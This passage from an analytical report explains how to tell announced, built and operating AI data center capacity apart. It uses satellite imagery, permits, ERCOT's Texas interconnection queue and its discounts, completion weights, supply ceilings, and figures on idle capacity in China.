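| Equipment deposit | Up to the whole deposit | Someone with money expects to build | Which site will get the equipment |
| Foundations | The cost of the work | Construction at this site | How many buildings will follow, and when |
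| Cooling units | Much of the construction cost | A rough upper limit on IT power | Whether there are chips inside |
| Power drawn | Construction cost and part of the cost of the chips | Equipment is running | Who is using it, and for what |

The order is approximate. Land can cost far more than a permit, but the buyer can resell it, perhaps at a profit if the site has power by then. Power agreements vary widely. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention a deal in which Meta pays the utility Entergy for the full construction and operation of a dedicated power plant. Abandoning that deal would be very expensive, but other agreements may commit the customer to much less.

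A deposit on power equipment costs a developer far more than a grid study. Buyers of on-site power systems now usually pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The power plant for OpenAI's Ohio campus will cost roughly $3.3 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 300 MW of generation would cost about $1 billion and the deposit would be $100 to $150 million, at least a thousand times the minimum fee for a grid study in Texas. However, outsiders seldom see these payments, and a company with several sites can send the equipment to any of them.

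SynMax treats land clearing as the first sign that a developer has put serious money at risk, but it doesn't prove that every planned building will be built. The developer of the Shackelford County campus in Texas planned ten buildings with 1.4 GW, all due in the second half of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images in early April showed six cleared plots, with construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year. Oracle was still waiting in November to hand over the first racks, so the one active plot was a much better guide to 2026 capacity than the ten planned buildings.

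Even expensive cooling units don't prove that a site has computing capacity. By Epoch AI's cost figures, a developer can finish a building, cool it and connect it to the grid for about a third of the full cost, without installing any computers.

### Epoch AI's rule

Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and its analysts judge that the project has a "significant chance" of completion. Epoch doesn't say what probability counts as significant, so outsiders can check whether construction has started but not whether a project meets the second condition.

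The analysts first find sites, mostly through news reports, other databases and social media. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a data center from a warehouse, they look for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation. They estimate IT power from the type, number and size of the cooling units. These estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of other available figures, though equipment specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two.

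The analysts then compare as many sources as they can find. For one building at Abilene, they had six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW. Across eight buildings the range is 1.1 to 1.5 GW, so the sources differ by about 400 MW even at one of the best-documented campuses in the world.

Epoch waits for construction before listing a site, so its list leaves out nearly all of the projects that exist only as announcements. It also leaves out most of the capacity that will open more than two or three years from now. A campus that breaks ground in 2028 and opens in 2030 won't be on a list made in 2026, however solid its finances. The list is useful for estimating capacity at the end of 2027, but it can't support a forecast for 2031, and a lack of new sites at the end of Epoch's timeline doesn't mean that companies plan to stop building.

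The rule also applies to whole sites, so a forecast can still include unbuilt capacity at a listed campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) forecasts 1,000 MW of IT power at a campus in Abu Dhabi by January 2028. Epoch had seen only two buildings there, totaling 200 MW, and no clear sign of work on any others, so four-fifths of the forecast is based on plans. Epoch was stricter with Huawei's Horinger campus in China. Its projection for early 2028 includes a building under construction but excludes one that had not been started and a rumored expansion to as many as 50 buildings.

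The growth in Epoch's list from one edition to the next greatly overstates how much companies built that year. The list began with 13 US sites in November 2025 and had 99 sites a year later, but much of the increase came from covering more countries and adding campuses that already existed.

### SemiAnalysis's two-of-three test

SemiAnalysis tries to judge projects earlier, before there is anything to photograph. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a project generally begins to leave the high-risk group once it has at least two of the following, and preferably all three:

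- Secured land, through a purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long ground lease, an exclusivity agreement or control by an affiliated company
- A defined source of power, either a grid connection or equipment to generate power on site
- Approved permits for construction and, where necessary, for emissions from on-site generators

Orders for equipment with long delivery times are also crucial evidence, because they require deposits and capital. Data City has no disclosed site and no known permit, so a tracker could have put it in the high-risk group without buying satellite images.

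But a project can pass without a customer or the money to build. The owner of a site with a grid connection has land and power, and may only want to sell them. The test also wrongly treats the three items as interchangeable. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico arguably passes, since it has land under control and fuel cells on order, and its finished buildings also meet Epoch's construction rule. But it still has no gas pipeline or air permit, so it can't run the buildings. This is a good reason to require all three items.

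SemiAnalysis hasn't published how many projects that pass its test are eventually built, or how many that fail are built anyway. The test is plausible, and it can identify a likely project a year or more before the project would qualify under Epoch's rule. Still, it should be used to sort projects into groups, not to predict when one will open.

### Ajman: what the images contradicted

The Federation of American Scientists compared a developer's statements about a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with satellite images of the site. Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced the project in October 2024, with plans for 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* reported the company's promise that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025.

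Khazna also said it had already broken ground, and the images support this. An image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil where a road was going in.

On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but this claim fits the images much less well than the previous one. An image from April 3 shows large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end, where the builders had not finished the foundations. The study concludes that the statement was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further along than it was.

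The April image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so it can't show by itself whether the foundations and steel were finished when the announcement was made. The image doesn't rule out that builders completed both in those 18 days, but that is unlikely for a building of this size. Later images are better evidence. In late May and June, builders still seemed to be covering the foundation layer with concrete. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August, when the eastern end was still partly bare.

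It is also unclear what Khazna meant by "steel structures". MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* repeated the phrase without defining it. According to the study, the phrase might not refer to the metal framework in the images. TradeArabia reported that Khazna was using a modular design, so the company could conceivably have meant steel sections that were finished at a factory but not yet installed. Khazna therefore may not have lied, even though the images show that the frame was not standing in April.

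The same statement in April gave a new date, December 2026, for the "initial project phase". That phrase is vague too, but the new date almost certainly meant a delay of about 15 months. It was also realistic, because it fell 26 months after the first announcement, within the study's normal range of 18 to 30 months for a data center. The press release therefore overstated the progress but corrected the schedule, and an analyst who had learned to ignore Khazna's announcements would have missed the correction. In November 2026, Epoch AI still gave December as the expected date.

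Khazna's Ajman data center would have passed most of the tests in this section. Khazna had a site and had started work on it, and the local utility, EtihadWE, had announced that it would be the main power supplier. The project was real but still more than a year late. This is only one case, chosen partly because good images were available, so it is weak evidence of how often developers exaggerate.

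### New Jersey: reading capacity from the roof

The Nebius campus in New Jersey shows how an analyst can follow a late project almost month by month. DataOne, the developer, planned to build the first 50 MW in four months with precast concrete and prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared the companies' statements with the number of rooftop chillers, the refrigeration units that carry heat out of the building.

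| Date | What the companies said | What Knuhtsen and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September, 100 MW by the end of the year | |
| June 2025 | First delivery delayed to August | |
| September 2025 | The full 50 MW building is almost ready | Builders are installing chillers for only 25 MW |
| October 2025 | | Chillers for 25 MW are in place |
| December 15, 2025 | | Chillers for the other 25 MW are still going in |
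| January or February 2026 | | The first 50 MW is complete, on their estimate |

Late deliveries from suppliers caused about two months of the delay, according to a DataOne executive. The rest came from installing and testing the electrical and cooling equipment.

At the end of 2025, a tracker that had copied the March targets would have recorded 100 MW, one that counted the finished shell 50 MW, and one that counted chillers 25 MW. The chiller count was the most accurate, though it only set an upper limit on what was running. A building with cooling for 25 MW can't run 50 MW of computers for long, but it could easily be running only 10 MW. Knuhtsen and colleagues also had the companies' own statements to check against, which makes their figure of roughly 25 MW more credible than it would be from the image alone.

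The same method worked at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, where missing chillers revealed the delay. In its report for the second quarter of 2025, the company had mentioned weather and construction delays only in general terms and still expected to deliver by the end of the year.

### Is anything running?

A building may have all its cooling in place before its servers arrive, or even before its owner has the money to buy them. When SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* described Elon Musk's second large site in Memphis, his AI company, xAI, still had to raise the capital for the chips it planned to install there.

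Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists several signs of activity visible in satellite images: water vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and colored streaks on the cooling fans, which indicate that the blades are turning. One building on the Horinger campus was nearly complete in February 2025. In March 2026 it had its cooling towers, but there was no vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch first judged it operational in May 2026, so an analyst who had counted it in February 2025 would have been 15 months early.

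When there are no such signs, Epoch assumes by default that a site will start operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. Comparisons are harder because some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when its computers come online.

Direct measurements of heat or power are better evidence that a site is real. SynMax flies drones with thermal cameras over some sites to confirm that they are using electricity. Utilities occasionally publish how much power a site receives. In May 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Memphis utility said that xAI was receiving 150 MW at its first site there. But these measurements don't identify the equipment, because a cryptocurrency mine also uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat.

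Such evidence can also test claims that capacity is already running. In January 2026, Musk presented Colossus 2 as a 1 GW site. Epoch's analysts counted enough cooling for about 350 MW, too little for the 550,000 chips he had described, even in winter. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported the discrepancy. Epoch then expected the site to reach 1 GW in May, although two months earlier it had predicted February.

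Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) later put the site's IT power at 239 MW in January, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in mid-June. With Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and losses, facility power passed 1 GW between April and June, so Musk's claim was false when he made it but roughly true five months later.

Those three estimates are not fully independent of the company. Each is the server power given in a SpaceX filing for investors, multiplied by 1.14, Epoch's standard factor for other IT equipment. For June, this gives 946 MW, compared with about 850 MW estimated from the cooling equipment alone and about 900 MW from the gas turbines. The latter two are close enough to 946 MW to make the filing believable.

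### What images and permits miss

Some real capacity is hard to see. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Other operators put their chillers indoors. In spring 2025, Meta began installing chips in large fabric tents before the permanent buildings were ready. One of these projects came online faster than any other in SynMax's 2025 data, so an analyst who waited to see a roof and a row of chillers would have counted it too late.

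Analysts can also misidentify visible equipment. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and calculated 1.5 GW for a single building. The analysts noticed the error because the result was implausible for a building of that size. A similar mistake that produced a believable number might have stayed in the database.

Images also go out of date. Free low-resolution images are available every few days in clear weather, but they are too coarse for counting fans. A sharp new image can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, so trackers don't buy one of every site each month. When Epoch updated its page on the Abu Dhabi campus in November 2026, its latest high-resolution image was a year old. Epoch extrapolated from how the buildings had looked the previous autumn to forecast that the first 200 MW would open in December.

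Permits can fill some of these gaps, since they may give the number of buildings, the capacity of each generator and sometimes the owner's name. Cleanview found 312 pages about OpenAI's Abilene-era Stargate plans in a Texas permit database, filed under the name Longhorn Data Center. But many local governments don't put their permits online. Generator capacity is also becoming a less reliable guide to a site's size, because some of the largest AI data centers have much less backup power than they use.

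A permit also describes what a company may install, which can be quite different from what it has installed. At xAI's first Memphis site, the company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In neighboring Mississippi, regulators approved 41 permanent generators for Colossus 2 in March 2026, with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW. As of mid-May, the company had installed none of them. Cleanview estimated that the site had 59 other turbines, many on trailers, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. Someone who checked only for the approved generators would have wrongly concluded that one of the world's largest data centers had no power.

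## How are totals corrected when no one can check every site?

Checking one site takes permits, satellite images and an analyst's time, and the largest trackers follow thousands of sites. Forecasters therefore have to correct the total for most projects instead of checking each one. One correction is to multiply each project's capacity by its chance of completion. The other is to cap the total at what the supply of chips, turbines, transformers and labor allows.

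### Completion weights

A completion weight is the estimated chance, from 0 to 1, that a project will be running by the forecast date. Suppose a tracker lists 40 GW of projects in a country. Announcements are the only evidence for 30 GW of this, and a third of those are duplicates.

| Stage | Listed | Without duplicates | Weight | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 4 GW | 4 GW | 0.9 | 3.6 GW |
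| Power contract signed | 6 GW | 6 GW | 0.5 | 3.0 GW |
| Announced only | 30 GW | 20 GW | 0.1 | 2.0 GW |
| Total | 40 GW | 30 GW | | 8.6 GW |

The expected total is 8.6 GW, about a fifth of the list. If the last weight, for announced projects, is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the total rises to 12.6 GW. Raising the first weight from 0.9 to its maximum of 1 adds only 0.4 GW. The total depends most on the weight for announced projects, which also has the least evidence behind it. Leaving duplicates in adds 1 GW when that weight is 0.1 and 3 GW when it is 0.3.

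In The Economist's account, republished by the Hindustan Times, Bernstein's discounts amount to weights of 1 for Google and Amazon, about 0.5 for CoreWeave and Nebius, and 0 for O'Leary. Weighting by developer is easy when the developer is known, but it gives a company's vaguest plan the same weight as a data center it has half built.

Bernstein's weights also apply only to announced plans. A weight of 1 could be right for Google's and Amazon's public plans but much too high for their interconnection requests, because both companies reportedly ask utilities for several times more capacity than they need. Utilities use lower weights. Exelon, which serves the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, expects only about 14 GW (22%) of its 65 GW pipeline to materialize by 2040, according to Power Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn’t Break the Power Grid*.

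### The Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main power grid, has published weights based on what earlier projects did. It had good reason to, since a company could join the queue by filling out a form, according to the Texas Tribune. The Tribune also reports that ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025 under a process built for 40 to 50 projects. Requests grew from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the 11 months to October 2025, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. The queue passed 410 GW in April 2026 and later reached 474 GW, far above the grid's record demand. That record was 85.5 GW until July 22, 2026, when ERCOT (2026) recorded an unofficial peak of 91.1 GW.

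Most of the queue is at a very early stage. In its monthly report for April, ERCOT (2026) divided the requests as follows, including some sites that were already running:

| Stage | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved but not operating | 3.2 GW | 1% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1% |

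Not all of the first row is speculative. If ERCOT approves only part of the power a project requested, it moves the rest back into that row until someone finds a way to connect it.

### How ERCOT discounts the claims

A 2023 state law makes it harder for ERCOT to ignore weak requests. In transmission planning, ERCOT must accept a utility officer's letter vouching for a future customer, even if the customer has signed nothing. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, told ERCOT's board that the utilities' forecast of data center demand in 2030 had risen from 29.6 GW in the 2024 edition to 78.0 GW in the 2025 one. Part of the increase may be due to better reporting, since 17 utilities answered the second survey and only 7 answered the first.

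ERCOT then compared earlier promises with results. It used one set of discounts to plan the grid and another to forecast its own income, which comes from a fee on electricity.

| What happened to earlier projects | Discount for grid planning | Discount for ERCOT's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers due in 2022–2024 started about 220 days late on average | Delay of 180 days | Delay of 365 days |
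| Data centers due in 2022–2024 used 49.8% of the power requested | Count 49.8% | Count 49.8% |
| Of the load that officers had vouched for and that was due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025 | Count 55.4% | Count 20% |

Both percentages are applied to a data center with only an officer's letter, so a request for 100 MW counts as 27.6 MW. The two discounts may overlap. If a data center with a letter used half of its requested power, that shortfall could have lowered both averages, and multiplying them would count it twice, making the result too low. But the averages come from projects due by 2024, before most of the current queue existed. If recent requests are more speculative, 27.6 MW is too high.

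The budget column discounts the same projects more heavily, partly because the fee depends on energy used over the year rather than on peak demand. Vegas and colleagues also call the budget forecast deliberately conservative. ERCOT would run short of money if its budget assumed too many customers, whereas Texas could be left without enough power lines if grid planners assumed too few. A completion weight taken from someone else's forecast may include this kind of caution.

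By June 2025, ERCOT had reduced the planning discounts. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) counts every signed contract in full, drops the delay, and keeps the two percentages for projects with letters. This gives a peak of 150 to 156 GW in 2031, compared with 218 GW in the utilities' forecast.

### From percentages to a pass or fail

The official forecast is no longer based on those percentages. In April 2026, the utilities' figures implied a peak of 368 GW in 2032, which ERCOT described as "not a prediction of what will be built". In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state's Public Utility Commission two replacements, either a new success rate based on how many computing projects due by March 1, 2026 had started up, or counting projects that passed a set of entry tests. ERCOT recommended the second, and the commission adopted it on June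 18, according to ERCOT's June newsletter (ERCOT (2026)).

The tests belong to Batch Zero, a joint study of projects of at least 75 MW. ERCOT sorts each request into one of three categories:

- Base load: mature projects that get all the power they asked for
- Studied load: projects that may get some or all of it, depending on the study
- Excluded load: projects that must wait for a later batch

The new forecast uses the base load, which in effect counts each project fully or not at all. Depending on how they qualify, developers must show that they control a site and confirm that they have ordered equipment, hired contractors or found the customer who will use the building. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most projects also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24. For a 300 MW campus, that is $15 million, or 150 times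 the minimum study fee.

One outside estimate of how many projects would pass was far below the preliminary count. In June, *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) reported that the analytics firm Enverus expected 55 projects with 21.7 GW to enter the batch, while ERCOT expected at least 100 GW. In September, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (KERA News, 2026) reported preliminary results that included 362 projects with 191.8 GW and excluded 373 projects with more than 300 GW. Enverus had started from a list of 197 projects, which explains some of the gap. ERCOT warned that its numbers would change as developers disputed them.

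Even 191.8 GW is a poor forecast of what will be built, because it is about twice the grid's record demand and includes studied load. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit in August, and ERCOT must now verify the admitted projects before it begins the study. ERCOT (2026) plans to remove any project that fails the audit or does not respond, and to inspect some of the sites due to connect before April 2027.

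ERCOT expects to finish the audit on December 10, but other trackers may learn little about individual sites from it. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects had answered the audit's survey by December 3. Only six of more than 400 were willing to let ERCOT publish their answers.

Customers with final approval may also use far less power than they are allowed. By July 2026, ERCOT had approved large customers to draw 9,456 MW. Their individual peaks that month added up to 4,370 MW, or 46% of the approved amount. Some of these customers are not data centers, and others may still be installing equipment. But a forecaster who counted every approved megawatt in full would have estimated more than twice that month's combined peak use.

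### False projects or poor ones?

Texas also tried to discourage weak requests. Senate Bill 6, signed in 2025, requires large customers to prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. They must also let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, adds that they must disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. As he describes it, the rule doesn't cover requests in other states, so a developer requesting power for one planned campus in both Texas and Ohio could still appear in both states' forecasts.

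Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed after the law introduced these conditions. The total still grew from 410 GW to 474 GW in 2026, so the law has at best slowed its growth.

The effect was much larger in Ohio, where requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell by more than half after it tightened its terms. Catenaa's *‘Phantom’ Data Centers Skew US Power Forecasts* (2025) reports that removing opportunistic applications in Ohio reduced projected demand by 60%, but it doesn't name the utility or give the underlying totals. According to Power Magazine, new data centers in Ohio must pay for at least 85% of their projected energy use. A developer who asked for 300 MW but used only 100 MW would pay for 255 MW, which discourages inflated requests as well as false ones.

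It isn't clear from the 60% drop what kind of project left. The forecast improved if the missing requests were duplicates or bluffs, but it may now be too low if some were real campuses whose developers couldn't afford the terms.

Fees screen out projects with a low expected value, whether or not their developers are honest. The developer described earlier, who asks four utilities to connect one campus, has a 40% chance of success with each. If a usable place is worth $10 million, the first request is worth $4 million. The second matters only if the first fails, so it is worth $2.4 million, and the third and fourth are worth about $1.4 million and $0.9 million. At a fee of $100,000 per request, all four are worth filing.

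ComEd, Chicago's electric utility, charges $1 million for requests of 50 MW or more. At that price, the developer would drop only the fourth request, leaving two duplicates in the queues. A newcomer with one genuine project and an 8% chance of success would give up, because its request is worth only $0.8 million.

Paperwork requirements can also exclude real projects. ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers must submit for Batch Zero, and about 18% were acceptable the first time. Developers get 24 days to correct them. By late July, ERCOT had also received 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules. Nine concerned the deadline for posting security, and 21 came from projects without the required study. A developer may miss a deadline because it has no money or because its bank or utility was slow.

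Some rejected projects may be built without the grid. A campus that generates all its own power and has no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). Kern mentions one such plant, which Chevron is building for Microsoft. A tracker that deleted every project missing from the queue would miss these sites.

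The best way to judge a filter would be to follow the projects it rejected and see how many open anyway, in another state or with their own power. Until someone does this, a filtered queue is not a count of real projects, though it is a better starting point than an unfiltered one.

### Ceilings on the total

A data center needs chips, power, electrical equipment and workers, so the scarcest of them limits how much companies can build. Forecasters can apply this limit after weighting the projects:

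- Forecast = the smallest of the weighted total and the capacity that chips, power, equipment and labor would each allow

Suppose the country in the example above can get only enough chips for 7 GW. The forecast is then 7 GW whether the weight for announced projects is 0.1 or 0.3, so the least certain weight no longer matters. The forecaster has to estimate the chip supply instead, including the share that will go to other countries.

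A ceiling can lower the forecast even when the ceiling is above the expected total. If the last weight is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the total is either 8.6 or 12.6 GW, with an average of 10.6 GW. If there are only enough chips for 11 GW, the higher total drops to 11 GW and the average falls to 9.8 GW.

Vegas and colleagues suggested a similar check for electricity, based on the fastest past growth in power generation in Texas. Companies there added more than 27 GW of gas plants in five years in the early 2000s, and almost 25 GW of wind and solar capacity in the three years before April 2025. At the second rate, about 8 GW a year, they would add 50 GW in six years. In 2025, utilities forecast that peak demand would grow by 124 GW over the same number of years, from 94 to 218 GW. ERCOT's discounted forecast still implied growth of 56 to 62 GW.

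This ceiling is approximate. Wind and solar farms often produce less than their full capacity, which lowers it. Generators at the data centers and unused capacity at existing plants raise it, and companies may exceed the record pace. But the 2026 forecast of 368 GW would require about 277 GW more than the July peak, over five times what the record pace would deliver, and no plausible adjustment would make up the difference.

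For AI data centers, chips and labor may be the tighter limits. The Economist reports that shortages of chips and workers have worried developers far more than government restrictions have. It also reports that the share of the pipeline that is delayed or canceled has stayed at about 10% over the past year. That is far below most delay estimates for 2026, perhaps because the pipeline includes many projects that are not yet due.

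### Errors that don't cancel out

If the projects' fates are independent, the total for a large number of them is likely to be close to its expected value. Suppose the 6 GW with power contracts consists of 20 projects of 300 MW, each with a 50% chance of opening on time. The expected total is 3 GW, with a 96% chance that the result will be between 1.8 and 4.2 GW.

Now suppose all 20 projects need transformers from the same few factories. Each project has an 80% chance of opening on time in a good year and a 20% chance in a bad year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. The expected total is still 3 GW, but the result will probably be close to either 4.8 GW or 1.2 GW. Adding more projects that depend on the same factories doesn't make the total easier to predict, because a transformer shortage affects them all at once.

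Political decisions can have the same effect. When Abbott ordered the audit, ERCOT stopped approving connections for large data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Seventeen of these projects, with 6.6 GW of planned peak demand, had completed every other step. A forecaster would reasonably have given each one a weight close to 1, but this one order delayed all of them.

A shortage can also make the national total easier to predict than the individual sites. If chips are the limit and one campus fails, another can buy its chips. The total then stays close to what the chip supply allows, although nobody can say in advance which campuses will be built.

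### Counting the chips

Chip sales can also show how much existing capacity a tracker has missed. Epoch AI compares the computing capacity of AI chips sold with the capacity at the sites in its database. This comparison gives a coverage estimate of 45%, with a range of 30% to 78%.

For every million H100-equivalents on the list, then, about 1.2 million are running somewhere else, with a range of 0.3 to 2.3 million. Some of this capacity is at sites Epoch leaves out on purpose, since it mostly covers data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and some is at sites it hasn't found. Epoch considers sites below 100 MW a likely gap because each attracts little attention but together they could hold a lot of chips.

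Chip sales are also an imperfect measure of operating capacity, because a chip may wait in a warehouse or an unfinished building for longer than the quarter that Epoch allows. The comparison also doesn't show where the missing capacity is.

The right correction depends on the list. An analyst who starts with the Texas queue has to remove most of it, while one who uses Epoch's list to estimate today's worldwide capacity has to roughly double its total. Discounting Epoch's operating sites for phantom projects would make the estimate worse, because those sites exist and the main error is missing capacity.

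## How far apart are announced, built and used capacity in China?

Many data centers in China are finished but hardly used, so the number of finished buildings is also a poor guide to computing activity. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarizes the best-known figures, which come from a March 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review. KZ Consulting counted over 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024. A state-affiliated industry body reported that companies had finished at least 150 new data centers by the end of 2024. Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused.

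Some of the 150 data centers may come from plans older than 2023, and a project announced in late 2024 had no time to open that year, so 30% is not a reliable completion rate. The 80% measures computing capacity, and a few large, empty sites could account for much of it, so it doesn't mean that customers used only a fifth of the data centers.

The count of 500 announcements is rough, and others have repeated it with different dates. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* dates the announcements to between late 2023 and early 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* dates them to 2023 alone. The figure of 150 is a minimum. The 80% figure is the weakest, because it is an upper limit from press reports. The contractors and managers who spoke to MIT Technology Review knew of empty buildings but could not measure use across the country. Data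 Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) described the same problem six months earlier, but it also relied on Chinese media.

Newer figures come from government agencies and their research institutes. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a Chinese commentary, collects several of them, including estimates from the state research institute CAICT (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) and the server maker Inspur.

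| What was counted | Who counted it | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced projects | KZ Consulting | 2023–2024 | Over 500 |
| Finished new data centers | Industry body | End of 2024 | At least 150 |
| Unused new capacity | Chinese press | Early 2025 | Up to 80% |
| AI computing centers in use | National Data Administration | June 2026 | Over 500 |
| AI centers under construction or planned | National Data Administration | June 2026 | Nearly 400 |
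| Share of available AI chip-hours used | CAICT | 2025 | 36.8% |
| Average use of AI computing centers | Inspur's research institute | 2026 | About 30% |
| Share of racks occupied, all data centers | Industry ministry | June 2026 | 71.4% |

CAICT's and Inspur's figures suggest that 63 to 70% of AI computing time goes unused, so the press was right that much of the capacity was idle. But CAICT's figure probably covers only a small part of China's chips. It is based on 3.8 billion available chip-hours, equivalent to about 434,000 chips running all year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts more than 3 million chips in China from Nvidia and Huawei alone. Some arrived during 2025 and could not have run all year, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. CAICT may have left out the chips that large technology companies run for themselves, and Alibaba's chief executive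 says almost none of his company's chips are idle.

The 71.4% figure is easy to misread. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls it the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities. According to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026), the Communist Party newspaper Study Times describes the same number as rack occupancy. Rack occupancy counts racks that contain equipment, even if that equipment is idle.

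### Idle or unbuilt?

Suppose a city announces a center for 10,000 AI chips. "Unused" could describe any of the first three rows below.

| State of the center | Operational capacity | Capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has built it | None | None |
| The building is finished but has no chips | None | None |
| The chips are installed but have no customers | 10,000 chips | None |
| The chips run 30% of the time | 10,000 chips | Equal to 3,000 chips running all the time |

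A government estimating what China could run in an emergency should count the chips in the third row, because their owner could put them to work quickly, but an estimate of how much AI work Chinese companies do now should leave them out. The press reports of 80% unused capacity don't separate empty buildings from idle chips. Huxiu gives the example of a mostly empty new facility in western China, which was designed for 100,000 domestic chips but has less than 20% of its racks filled. A tracker that recorded the facility's advertised size could overstate its operational capacity at least fivefold.

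The explanation for idle capacity has changed since 2025. Sixth Tone attributed it to weak demand after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that good models need less computing than expected and many competitors stopped training their own. By late 2026, Chinese companies were short of chips. Huxiu estimates that the chipmaker SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year on its most advanced line, compared with demand for at least 4.2 million. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* reports that Chinese companies had ordered about 6 million of one Nvidia model but expected only tens of thousands in the next four months. Counting chip orders as capacity would therefore overstate it, as counting announced data centers does.

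Idle data centers do little to relieve China's shortage of useful chips. According to Study Times, some local-government-backed companies bought mid- and low-end chips that are inadequate for newer AI models. SemiAnalysis, cited by The Korea Times, says older data centers were often physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert.

Beijing has also started to review projects more strictly. Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg and its research arm BloombergNEF, reports that large projects now need central approval before construction, a rule meant to limit speculative and duplicate investment. This could make future lists of Chinese projects more reliable, though the lists may still be long. In July 2026, the national planning agency told developers to match projects to demand but also cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) in new investment in computing networks by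 2030.

### Why local governments keep building

Huxiu traces the empty racks to the way China evaluates local officials. The central government wants the country to be self-sufficient in computing, which is hard to measure in one city. Local performance reviews instead measure investment, racks, computing capacity and completed plans. An AI computing center improves all four. The companies that might rent it care about the cost of running a model and the reliability of the chips, which the reviews don't cover.

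American developers can sometimes profit from a campus they never build. Chinese officials have more reason to finish the building, but they may get the same credit whether or not anyone rents it, which may be why idle buildings are such a large part of the problem in China.

National plans strengthen the incentive. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies, set computing targets for each year from 2023 to 2025. Another program, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", encourages construction in the west, where land and electricity are cheap. Sixth Tone reports that state-owned companies such as China Mobile rushed in with local support, and that the spending also attracted speculators. Huxiu counts 458 tenders for AI computing centers in 2024 and mentions that one county in Shandong planned to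 spend 1.5 billion yuan on a single center. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, July 2026) describes towns and counties winning investments from major cities.

Cheap electricity may be a poor reason to build in the west. Irene and Nick, in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, note that planners justified the program by saying electricity can make up 70% of a data center's operating costs. But chips and construction cost far more than operation. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the total cost of a 400 MW facility over three years. They think poorer western provinces may lose the most from the program.

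State money can keep weak projects going. Local state-owned investment companies pay for many of the centers, and Study Times warns that they may not recover their costs. Construction continues in heavily indebted Guizhou province, although researchers doubt that it brings many local jobs, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills*. Some projects still run out of money before they open. The company behind a center in Guangzhou stopped all work in early 2026 because its shareholders had not paid in their capital, according to Huxiu.

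### What is an exaflop?

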